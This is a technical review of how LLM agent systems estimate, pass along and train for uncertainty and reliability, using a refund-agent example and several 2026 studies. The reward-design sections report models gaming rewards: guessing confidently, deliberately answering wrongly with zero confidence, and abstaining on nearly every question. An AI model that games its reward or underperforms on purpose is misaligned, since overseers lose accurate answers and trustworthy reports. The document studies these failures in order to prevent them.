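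King and colleagues designed a method for cases where the developer has only the text of a single run. A model splits the claim that the agent completed its task into narrower claims that must all be true. In the headphones example, these claims might be that the agent chose the right order, the fault qualifies for a refund and the money went to the right account. The model then links each claim to evidence in the run and marks whether the evidence supports it, undermines it or leaves it unverified. Separate model calls rate the narrowest claims, and the overall confidence is the product of these ratings.

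After the coin example, multiplying again may seem strange. It is exact only if the claims are independent once the rater has seen the run. Reading the finished run probably removes some of the dependence, since the rater can see whether an early mistake affected later steps. King and colleagues found violations of the assumption, but the method still performed well. These are the results with Qwen-3.8 27B as the rater, compared with asking the same model for one overall score:

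| Tasks | Success rate | One score: ECE | One score: AUROC | Graph: ECE | Graph: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 73.3% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Office work | 39.2% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Long tasks | 48.9% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Calibration improved greatly, but the ranking did not improve overall. Multiplying several ratings below 1 lowers the final score, which helps when a single score would be too high. With Qwen as the rater, the average confidence on office work was 0.39, the same as the success rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average confidence was only 0.15, so the ECE rose to 0.24, although AUROC improved to 0.67. Calibration therefore depends partly on how strict the rater is.

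A test on separate development tasks also suggests that the improvement comes from the multiplication. Showing the model the graph but asking for one overall score gave an ECE of 0.35, only slightly below the 0.38 without a graph. Having the model rate each claim separately and multiplying the ratings lowered the ECE to 0.10.

Better calibration can improve decisions even without a better ranking. King and colleagues calculated the average payoff from accepting or rejecting runs at different levels of risk, on a scale where rejecting everything gives 0. On office work, the average payoff was −0.57 with Qwen's single score and 0.08 with the graph. The graph costs about four to seven cents per run, and the runs themselves cost between 15 cents and just over a dollar on average.

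The method needs no training, and its calibration carried over to software tasks in two other agent systems. ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.05 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and from 0.19 to 0.11 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. However, AUROC also fell, from 0.63 to 0.61 for Codex and from 0.64 to 0.54 for Claude Code. For Claude Code, the scores reflected the agent's overall success rate fairly well but barely helped identify which runs to check.

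A mistake can lower an agent's final confidence even after the agent corrects it. In one office task, the agent tried to create a support case with a status that the system rejected, then corrected the status and completed the task. The graph included the rejection but not the correction, so the claim about following policy received only 0.10. Two other claims received 0.95 and 0.93, but because the scores were multiplied, they could not offset the low one, and the final confidence was 0.08. A person reading the graph could trace the low score to that claim, find the correction in the run and accept the result.

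## How doubt is lost when one component hands work to another

A handoff is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. In the refund system, the component that reads the policy may pass its decision to the component that makes the payment. The payment component usually receives the decision without any indication of how uncertain it was.

### How a near-tie becomes a plain "yes"

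Suppose the shop's policy covers manufacturing faults for a year but excludes wear. The agent estimates a 52% chance that a crackle after five weeks counts as a fault and a 48% chance that it counts as wear. It chooses the likelier reading and records "eligible: yes". Another customer's headphones never switched on, and the agent estimates a 98% chance that they qualify. It again records "eligible: yes". The payment component receives the same value in both cases, with no indication that the first decision was much less certain.

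Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this confidence laundering. An uncertain decision is passed on as, for example, a completed field or a valid tool call, and the next component treats it as more certain than it is. They measure the lost uncertainty by the entropy of the options before the handoff. That entropy is 0.69 for the crackling headphones and 0.10 for the dead ones. After the handoff, only one option remains, so the entropy is 0 in both cases.

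The same thing can happen with search results. One of their examples is the question of where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, but an agent might pass on only that Hans Zimmer wrote the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Both statements look certain, and the next component has no sign that the question was ambiguous.

Shi and colleagues also compared several models with and without an uncertainty signal attached to the earlier output. They report that the signal reduced overconfidence in every model.

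### What a component can pass along

The obvious remedy is to attach a confidence score, but there are other options:

| What is passed along | What it preserves | Cost | Does it work between makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single score | The amount of doubt | A few tokens | Yes, but each source needs its own calibration |
| A written explanation | Some of the reasons for doubt | More text for every later step to read | Yes, but models may react differently to the wording |
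| The rejected alternatives | What else the answer could be | A short list, and perhaps extra samples to find it | Yes, as text |
| The source of the evidence | Where to check the answer | A short reference, plus the time to look it up | Yes, if both components can open the source |
| The model's internal state | The most detail, including doubts the model doesn't put into words | Access to the model's internals and a trained component to read them | Generally not |

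A score of 0.52 for the crackling headphones is enough for the payment component to act cautiously. If the agent adds that the alternative is "wear", the component can also determine that it needs an inspection and that another search of the policy won't help.

Shi and colleagues tested how much doubt survives some of these handoffs. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered questions from HotpotQA with a web search. The researchers ran each question 20 times and used the semantic entropy of the answers to label the model's uncertainty as high or low. Another component then tried to predict that label from what it received:

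| Received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal state was clearly the most informative, but this doesn't show that a single number is inadequate. The labels came from semantic entropy, so passing along that number would have allowed almost perfect prediction. The score used in the test must have been much weaker. The accuracy figures also need a baseline, because 79% of the questions had high uncertainty under a strict definition in the paper. If the test used that definition, a component that always predicted "high" would have been as accurate as one that read the written description.

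The experiment also measures whether the first model's answers vary, not whether they are wrong. It would be more useful to test whether the next component can correct a mistake.

### LProp

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a later method from the same group, passes along the alternatives and the internal state together. The same model acts as source and receiver. The source reads private evidence and lists possible answers. For each answer, it passes on a probability and a set of numbers (64 in the yes/no and multiple-choice tests) that summarise its internal state. The receiver gets this package, the question and new public evidence, but never the private text. A small trained network then updates the probabilities, while the language model stays unchanged.

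The update has two steps:

w̃ᵢ = (1 − α) · bᵢ + α · pᵢ

wᵢ ∝ w̃ᵢ · exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited probability of answer i, pᵢ is its probability according to the new evidence, and α is the weight given to the new evidence. The network calculates the adjustment ρᵢ from the internal state and the evidence. The final probabilities wᵢ are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the source passes on 50% for a refund, 40% for a repair and 10% for a refusal. A newly found warranty page suggests 20%, 70% and 10%. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 35%, 55% and 10%. If the network sets ρ to 0.5 for a repair and 0 for the others, the final probabilities are about 26%, 67% and 7%. (For yes/no questions, LProp sets α to 0 and relies on the adjustment alone.)

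On one multiple-choice statistics question, the source gave 92% to a wrong answer and 5% to the right one. The right answer rose to 77% after the receiver got a worked derivation and to 87% after it got a check of that derivation. Shi and colleagues picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such recoveries happen.

The full tests used Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks. In all eight combinations, LProp had a higher F1 and AUROC than four earlier methods, including UProp and AUQ. With Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, LProp got 83.1% right, compared with 78.7% for the best earlier method. On mathematics, its lead with the same model was only 0.3 points. LProp also used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average. However, its network trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions per task, which AUQ and UProp don't need, so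 some of the advantage may come from that training.

A further test with Qwen3-8B changed what the source passed on but kept the new evidence the same. The table gives the number of right answers:

| Version | BoolQ (1,000 questions) | StrategyQA (480) | Mathematics (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's first answer | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
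| Text summary of the private evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Full LProp | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Across the four tasks, full LProp got 126 more questions right than the version with probabilities only, and the 128-token text summary got 91 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that can be written as text, which models from different makers can exchange.

LProp is hard to use between components from different makers because it needs access to a model's hidden states, and changing the model may require retraining the parts that read them. It also can't find an answer that the source never listed. On HotpotQA, where the source listed at most four answers, full LProp corrected only 21 of the 267 initial mistakes.

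### Can the next component reassess the answer?

A developer might object that none of this is necessary, because the payment component can check the decision itself. Given the customer's message and the policy page, it can identify a crackle as a harder case than headphones that never switched on. A different model might even assess the case more accurately than the first.

Shi and colleagues accept that reassessment is useful and often necessary, but they argue that it can't restore what the handoff removed. Let π₁ and π₂ be the agent's beliefs in the two cases, Φ the step that turns beliefs into an output, and g any method of estimating doubt from that output. Then

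if Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), then g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂))

A component that sees only "eligible: yes" must give both decisions the same score. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a component that can also see the evidence.

Even that component can't recover everything. The first agent may have seen something that nobody passed on, such as a chat in which the customer mentioned dropping the headphones. It may also have nearly chosen a different search that would have found a different page. Reassessment also repeats work, and a component that shares the first agent's misreading will approve the mistake. The shop could use the first agent's doubts to decide which cases to reassess, and pass along the evidence for those cases.

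### Keeping the meaning of a score

A score can also survive a handoff and still mislead. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe three ways in which this happens:

- **Semantic drift:** the score changes meaning when a component converts it. The agent turns 0.52 into "likely", and the next component reads "likely" as 0.8.
- **Object drift:** a score for one thing becomes a score for another. A search engine gives a policy page a relevance of 0.9, and a later component treats this as a 90% chance that the refund is right.
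- **Role mismatch:** a component uses a score for a decision it can't support. A score that was good enough to rank three drafts becomes the threshold for paying.

Better calibration of the original score would not prevent any of these problems. Xia and colleagues therefore argue that uncertainty should be part of the interface contract, the agreement about what one component sends another. They want each score to be labeled with what it refers to and the decision it is meant for. They also track whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it.

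A single confidence score is easy to pass between components, but it leaves out what it applies to and under what conditions. Richer forms, such as a range of probabilities, keep more of this information, but the receiving component has to be able to use them.

For the headphones, a workable record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision | Eligible |
| Probability that the decision is right | 0.52, from the policy agent |
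| Main alternative | Not eligible, because the crackle is wear |
| Evidence | Returns policy, version of 3 March |
| Still unknown | Whether the crackle is a manufacturing fault |
| Suitable use | Choosing whether to inspect, not approving payment |

Developers often connect components through shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for tools and data and Agent2Agent for communication between agents. Adding a "confidence" field to a standard would not be enough to prevent the three problems, because the sender and receiver must also agree on what the number refers to and how it was calculated. A field for provenance, the record of where information came from, would not be enough either, since a link to a policy page is of limited use without the version that the agent read.

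### Guesses that return as facts

Memory is a handoff from an agent to its later self or to other agents. Lin and colleagues describe two recurring problems. An agent can store a guess and later treat it as a fact, and an entry that was right when stored can go out of date while still looking relevant.

Suppose the agent approves the refund with 52% confidence and saves the note "this model of headphones has a manufacturing fault". A month later, another customer reports a crackle. The agent finds the note, becomes 80% confident that the second pair is faulty, and saves another note. When a third customer makes a request, the agent finds two notes that seem to support each other, although both come from the same guess. If several agents share the memory, they can all repeat the mistake.

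Storing the original 52% with the note would help, but the number also needs updating. If a technician later finds that the crackle came from a phone app, both the note and its score are wrong. Linking each note to its evidence would let the agent find and correct everything that depended on the guess.

Lin and colleagues mention systems that calibrate shared memory before using it or attach confidence to stored facts. But they found few methods designed specifically to decide when an agent should save or delete an entry, or how far it should trust its own notes. This kind of error is also easy to miss in testing because, as Xia and colleagues note, tests that look at one run at a time can't detect a problem that builds up across runs.

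### How errors pass between agents

When several agents work on one task, each may be confident in its own step while relying on someone else's mistake. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate this inherited risk. Their method treats the run as a graph in which each output is linked to the earlier outputs it used. The estimated chance that output v is wrong is

r_v = 1 − (1 − u_v) · Πₚ (1 − αₚᵥ · rₚ)

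Here u_v is the agent's uncertainty about its own work, rₚ is the total uncertainty of an earlier output p, and αₚᵥ is the chance that the agent accepts p if p is wrong. In practice, the agent itself reports how far it accepted each earlier output.

One of their examples is a school mathematics question: four painters work for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, so how many hours does each one put in? The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divide this by four and get 47.25, while a third gets it right. A fourth agent, the summariser, follows the first two:

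| Earlier agent | Answer | Uncertainty | Acceptance by the summariser | Inherited risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Science | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Code | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The summariser puts its own uncertainty at only 0.10. The formula gives

r = 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 ≈ 0.469

which is a much better warning. The summariser had all three answers in front of it, including the right one, so this is also a case where reassessment failed.

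Liu and colleagues tested systems of four agents on mathematics, medical questions and programming. The agents worked in a chain, reported to a summariser or exchanged complete solutions. These are the AUROCs for the final answer on medical questions, with Qwen3-8B and stated confidence:

| Layout | Final agent's own score | With inherited risk, all acceptances set to 1 | With reported acceptances |
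|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.600 | 0.785 | 0.791 |
| Summariser | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| Exchange of solutions | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.854 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from counting earlier uncertainty at all. The reported acceptances add at most 0.006 here, and at most 0.044 on the other two tasks. Gains elsewhere were often smaller, and AUROC fell in a few cases. Across all the final-answer tests, the median relative improvement in AUROC was 7.3%.

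Errors spread more often when the next agent reports higher acceptance of the earlier answer. When the earlier answer was wrong, the next agent gave the same wrong answer in 5% of the cases with the lowest acceptance and 97% of those with the highest. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since an agent that makes the same mistake independently may also report that it agrees.

The formula is better suited to ranking outputs than to estimating probabilities. It assumes that errors from different sources are independent, but the mathematics and science agents made the same mistake. Under the formula, earlier agents can also never lower an agent's uncertainty about its own work, even if they all agree on a right answer. In a chain where every agent accepts everything, the formula multiplies the steps' reliabilities, so the total uncertainty never falls, however good the later agents are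 at correcting mistakes.

### When agreement is only repetition

Agreement between agents is evidence only to the extent that they reached their answers separately. Suppose half of all refund requests qualify, and three agents, each right 80% of the time, agree that a particular request does. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the second and third agents copied the first, the vote is still unanimous, but the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

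Lin and colleagues call the second case false consensus. One early, confident message spreads through the group and produces votes that look like separate opinions. Judges that never communicate can still share errors, as Kohli's panel of nine did, and communication adds another source of shared errors.

Lin and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues (2026) for detecting false consensus. It reconstructs which agents read which messages, then tests whether each agent would have voted differently without the messages it read. For example, if removing the first agent's message in a group of three changes the other two votes, the method discounts those two votes. This gives an estimate of how many independent opinions the group has.

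DebUnc, another system in Lin and colleagues' survey, attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message so that other agents can give doubtful messages less weight. But this also gives more influence to an agent that is confidently wrong. Models may be especially likely to defer to such an agent, because training on human preferences can teach them to give up a right answer when a user disagrees, and a confident objection from another agent looks much the same.

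A shop can reduce the problem by having each agent record its answer and confidence before reading the other agents' answers. If two of three agents first answer "not eligible" and switch after reading the third's confident "eligible", the final vote is unanimous, but the record still includes their original answers against the refund.

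## Training one model to search, check and report doubt

A developer can train one model to decide when to search, check its work, ask a question or stop, instead of connecting separate components. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes behavior that earns higher rewards more likely.

### How the training signal works

Suppose the shop trains its refund agent on past requests for which it knows the right decision. The agent attempts the headphones request six times. In two attempts, it searches for the page on faulty goods and correctly approves the refund. In the other four, it answers from memory and wrongly refuses. A right decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.33. GRPO, the method behind most of the results below, subtracts this average from each reward, so the right attempts score +0.67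 and the wrong ones −0.33. Training then makes the actions in the right attempts, including the searches, more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

An agent can learn when to search without being told, using a reward that checks only whether its final answer matches the reference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists Search-R1 as a system with this kind of reward. However, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-supported answer, and training also makes a pointless search more likely if it was part of a successful attempt.

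### Why rewarding correctness favours guessing

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an agent with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.30 from answering and 0 from abstaining. It therefore does better to answer, as it would with any chance above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring benchmarks by accuracy also rewards guessing. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

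One remedy is to pay the agent for abstaining. If abstaining earns t, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Another is to include the stated confidence q in the reward, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do:

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

If the chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

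For the agent with a 30% chance of being right, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 |

The agent now gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. It still gains from finding a better answer, because that expected reward, p², rises with p. This doesn't stop the agent from answering when it has only a 30% chance of being right, but it removes the benefit of sounding certain, so a later rule can use the stated confidence to send the case to a person.

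The formula also suggests that this reward could be hard to learn from when right answers are rare. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward for correctness, but only 0.0075 to the expected combined reward. One alternative is Xuan and colleagues' reward for agents with tools, which keeps the incentives for right and wrong answers strictly separate.

### Rewards that teach the model to give up

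*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when a model rewarded for both correctness and accurate confidence can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. If the confidence penalty has twice the weight of the correctness reward, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1), where p is its chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, for which the reward is 0.

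They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two sources missing from each question. These are the shares of right answers:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and confidence, equal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and confidence, double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

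With the double penalty, the largest relative losses were on the hardest questions, and some answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on ordinary HotpotQA but cut accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems, so one successful training run doesn't show that a reward is safe.

Rewarding abstention can fail in a similar way. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained it from scratch with a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. Abstaining is much easier than searching well, and an agent that always abstains never produces correct answers to learn from.

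Their own method sets the reward separately for each question, using the share p of earlier attempts that the model got right:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question that the model got right 5% of the time and 0.02 on one that it got right 90% of the time. Training also adjusts these rewards if the agent abstains more or less often than expected. The next results are for agents that first learned from 5,000 worked examples:

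| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Set for each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Compared with giving no reward for abstaining, the method reduced right answers by 2.3 points and wrong answers by 15.7 points, which most teams would consider a good trade. But the test questions came from the same three datasets as the training questions, so the agent may not abstain at the right times on other material.

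### Supervised training and selective search

A model can also learn to judge its answers from labelled examples, without a reward. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the two approaches in March 2026. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probabilities of its next token as a confidence score:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose 60% of the refund agent's decisions of a certain kind are right. Supervised training moves the probability of "Yes" towards 60%, because that fits the labels best. A reward for each correct verdict moves it towards 100%, because always saying "Yes" is correct 60% of the time, while saying it at random with 60% probability is correct only 52% of the time.

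Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways. DPO, the third method, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These are averages over seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training clearly worked best. The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence, but these figures only partly support that. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and slightly improved ECE, while DPO lowered AUROC and improved ECE. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how that earlier training affected its confidence. All seven tasks were also used in training, so the results don't show whether the better calibration would carry over to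 new tasks.

The researchers then used the confidence score to decide when to fetch documents for TriviaQA questions. If confidence in the answer from memory was below a threshold, the system fetched documents, answered again and kept the answer with the higher confidence.

| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 points |
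| Original | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 points |
| Original | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 points |
| Supervised | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 points |
| Supervised | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 points |
| Supervised | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 points |

After supervised training, the system got 95% of the possible gain while retrieving for 58% of questions. Retrieving for the same number of randomly chosen questions would get about 58% of the gain on average. The main improvement was that adjusting the threshold now changed how often the system retrieved. The original model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so moving its threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 had little effect on the retrieval rate. When both models retrieved for about 20% of questions, the trained model's advantage was small. Xie and colleagues didn't run this test on the GRPO and DPO versions, and a person still chose the threshold.

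Supervised training requires the right answer, which isn't always available. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends reinforcement learning when developers can see only the result of the action taken. If the shop pays a refund, for example, it may never learn whether a repair would have satisfied the customer.

### Learning when to search

Developers can penalize each search to discourage unnecessary ones, but the agent may then skip searches it needs. *SAAS* (2026) applies its penalty only when the final answer is right. For questions that the model can answer from memory, the penalty applies to every search. For other questions, it applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. *AutoSearch* (2026) gives the highest reward for stopping at the first point where the agent could answer correctly.

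*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* scores each decision to search or proceed by how reliable the agent's next conclusion would be. Before training, the researchers used 50,000 examples to fit a curve that turns token probabilities into an estimated chance of being right. If the agent proceeds without searching, its score is this estimate minus a fixed reference value. If it searches, its score is the estimate with the retrieved passages minus the estimate without them. For example, with a reference value of 0.60, a refund agent that proceeds with an estimate of 0.80 scores +0.20. A search that raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.75 scores +0.40.

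A misleading page can also raise the estimate, and the curve was fitted to conclusions made without the new passages. The researchers partly checked for this problem on 10,000 searches by the trained agent. On average, searches that raised estimated reliability more also improved accuracy more, as judged by another model.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 69.3% on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG, the best earlier trained agent. It also made fewer searches per question than HiPRAG (1.64 versus 1.76), searching less on simple questions and slightly more on those that needed several facts.

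Reinforcement learning used two of the seven datasets, and fitting the curve used three of the other five. Only PopQA and Bamboogle were completely new. The method scored 66.8% on PopQA, compared with 63.2% for HiPRAG, and 58.4% on Bamboogle, compared with 52.8%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gap there is seven questions.

Even this trained agent depended on a separate calibration step. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 61.2% without reliability scores, 61.9% with scores based on raw token probabilities, and 65.9% with scores from the fitted curve.

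### Learning to predict the outcome of a run

Training can also avoid the problem of combining confidence scores from separate steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B state after each action how likely it was to complete the whole task. The reward compared every one of these scores with the final outcome of the run. These are the results on ALFWorld's household chores for four versions of the reward:

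| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Success rate of the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |

Much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The higher AUROC is better evidence that the scores became more informative.

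When Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC didn't detectably improve. The agent had learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A refund agent with this skill could pass a difficult request to a person at the start, but it couldn't reliably choose between three attempts at the same request.

In TextWorld, another set of text games, training did improve comparisons between attempts at the same task during the first few steps. Hathidara retrained the agent for those games, so this doesn't show that the skill transfers without retraining.

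### One trained model or separate components

Damani and colleagues made the closest direct comparison. They used the combined reward to train one Qwen2.5-7B model to answer and state its confidence. They trained another for correctness only and added a separate classifier, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate whether that model's answers were right. The two systems had nearly the same accuracy on the training tasks.

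| Training task | Test | One model: ECE | One model: AUROC | Separate classifier: ECE | Separate classifier: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The single model ranked its answers better on unfamiliar datasets, but the classifier was clearly better on familiar mathematics. A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the single model's AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 as well, but lowered its accuracy on the other datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%.

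This experiment compares only ways to estimate confidence. Neither system could search, pass on a case or use a verifier from a different model family. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* compares its trained agent with a system that always searches once, which averaged 48.0%, and with prompt-based agents, the best of which averaged 48.1%. Those systems also lacked a separate verifier or router. None of these studies compares a trained agent with a full system of separate components, so there is no direct evidence on which is more dependable.

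The best argument for joint training is that the agent's decisions can adapt to one another. If an agent learns to search better, it can also learn to be more confident after searching, without anyone setting a new threshold. But people still have to choose how much each kind of mistake matters, which in Zhang and colleagues' method means setting γ, an exponent in the reward. Before the adjustment for how often the agent abstains, γ = 0.2 makes abstaining worthwhile when the chance of being right is below about 25%, and γ = 1 when it is below 50%. A shop manager would find a 25% threshold much easier to understand and change than γ.

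Separate components are easier to repair. If the shop extends its time limit for returns, an engineer can change one line in the date check and test it the same day. A trained agent may have learned the old limit from thousands of examples. The shop could still test the whole agent on labelled cases, but a failed test wouldn't show whether the search, the reasoning or the confidence was at fault. The shop would also have to repeat the test after each retraining.

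A separate verifier can also catch errors that training has taught the agent to make. If the grader used in training wrongly approves refunds for worn headphones, the agent learns both to approve them and to be confident about it. A technician or a verifier with better evidence could still catch the mistake.

The two approaches can work together. In Xie and colleagues' retrieval system, a trained model supplies the confidence and a separate rule acts on it. The refund shop could likewise train its agent to search and report doubt, and still have ordinary code check the order number, amount and date before issuing a refund.

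## The reliability properties a combined system needs

The shop has to define "reliable" before it can tell whether its refund agent is reliable. The usual measure, the average success rate, leaves out a lot, including whether failures are predictable. Two agents may both get 90% of refunds right, but one may fail only on warranty requests, which the shop can send to a person, while the other fails at random.

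### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, February 2026; revised version at ICML 2026) takes its definition of reliability from fields where failures can be fatal, such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four dimensions. A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. A robust agent keeps working when conditions change slightly. A predictable agent's confidence scores show when it is likely to fail. A safe agent, in the paper's narrow sense, does little damage when it fails.

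All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average distance between two runs' action frequencies |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's |
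| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and changed data formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
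| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it breaks one |

If the refund agent decides a request correctly in three of five runs, its outcome consistency on that request is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Four correct decisions give 0.36. Five correct decisions give 1, as do five wrong ones, because the metric measures agreement between runs, not accuracy.

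The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. It leaves out safety, because an average can hide rare disasters. For safety, a model reads each run and rates any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) in severity. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

This formula can also hide severe violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks.

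### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which test general assistants, and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an outside check. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores, which cover these ranges:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
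| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
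| Harm | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, tied for the lowest discrimination, 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in finding the tasks it had failed. The least accurate agent had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it failed the same tasks every time. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the current generation. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

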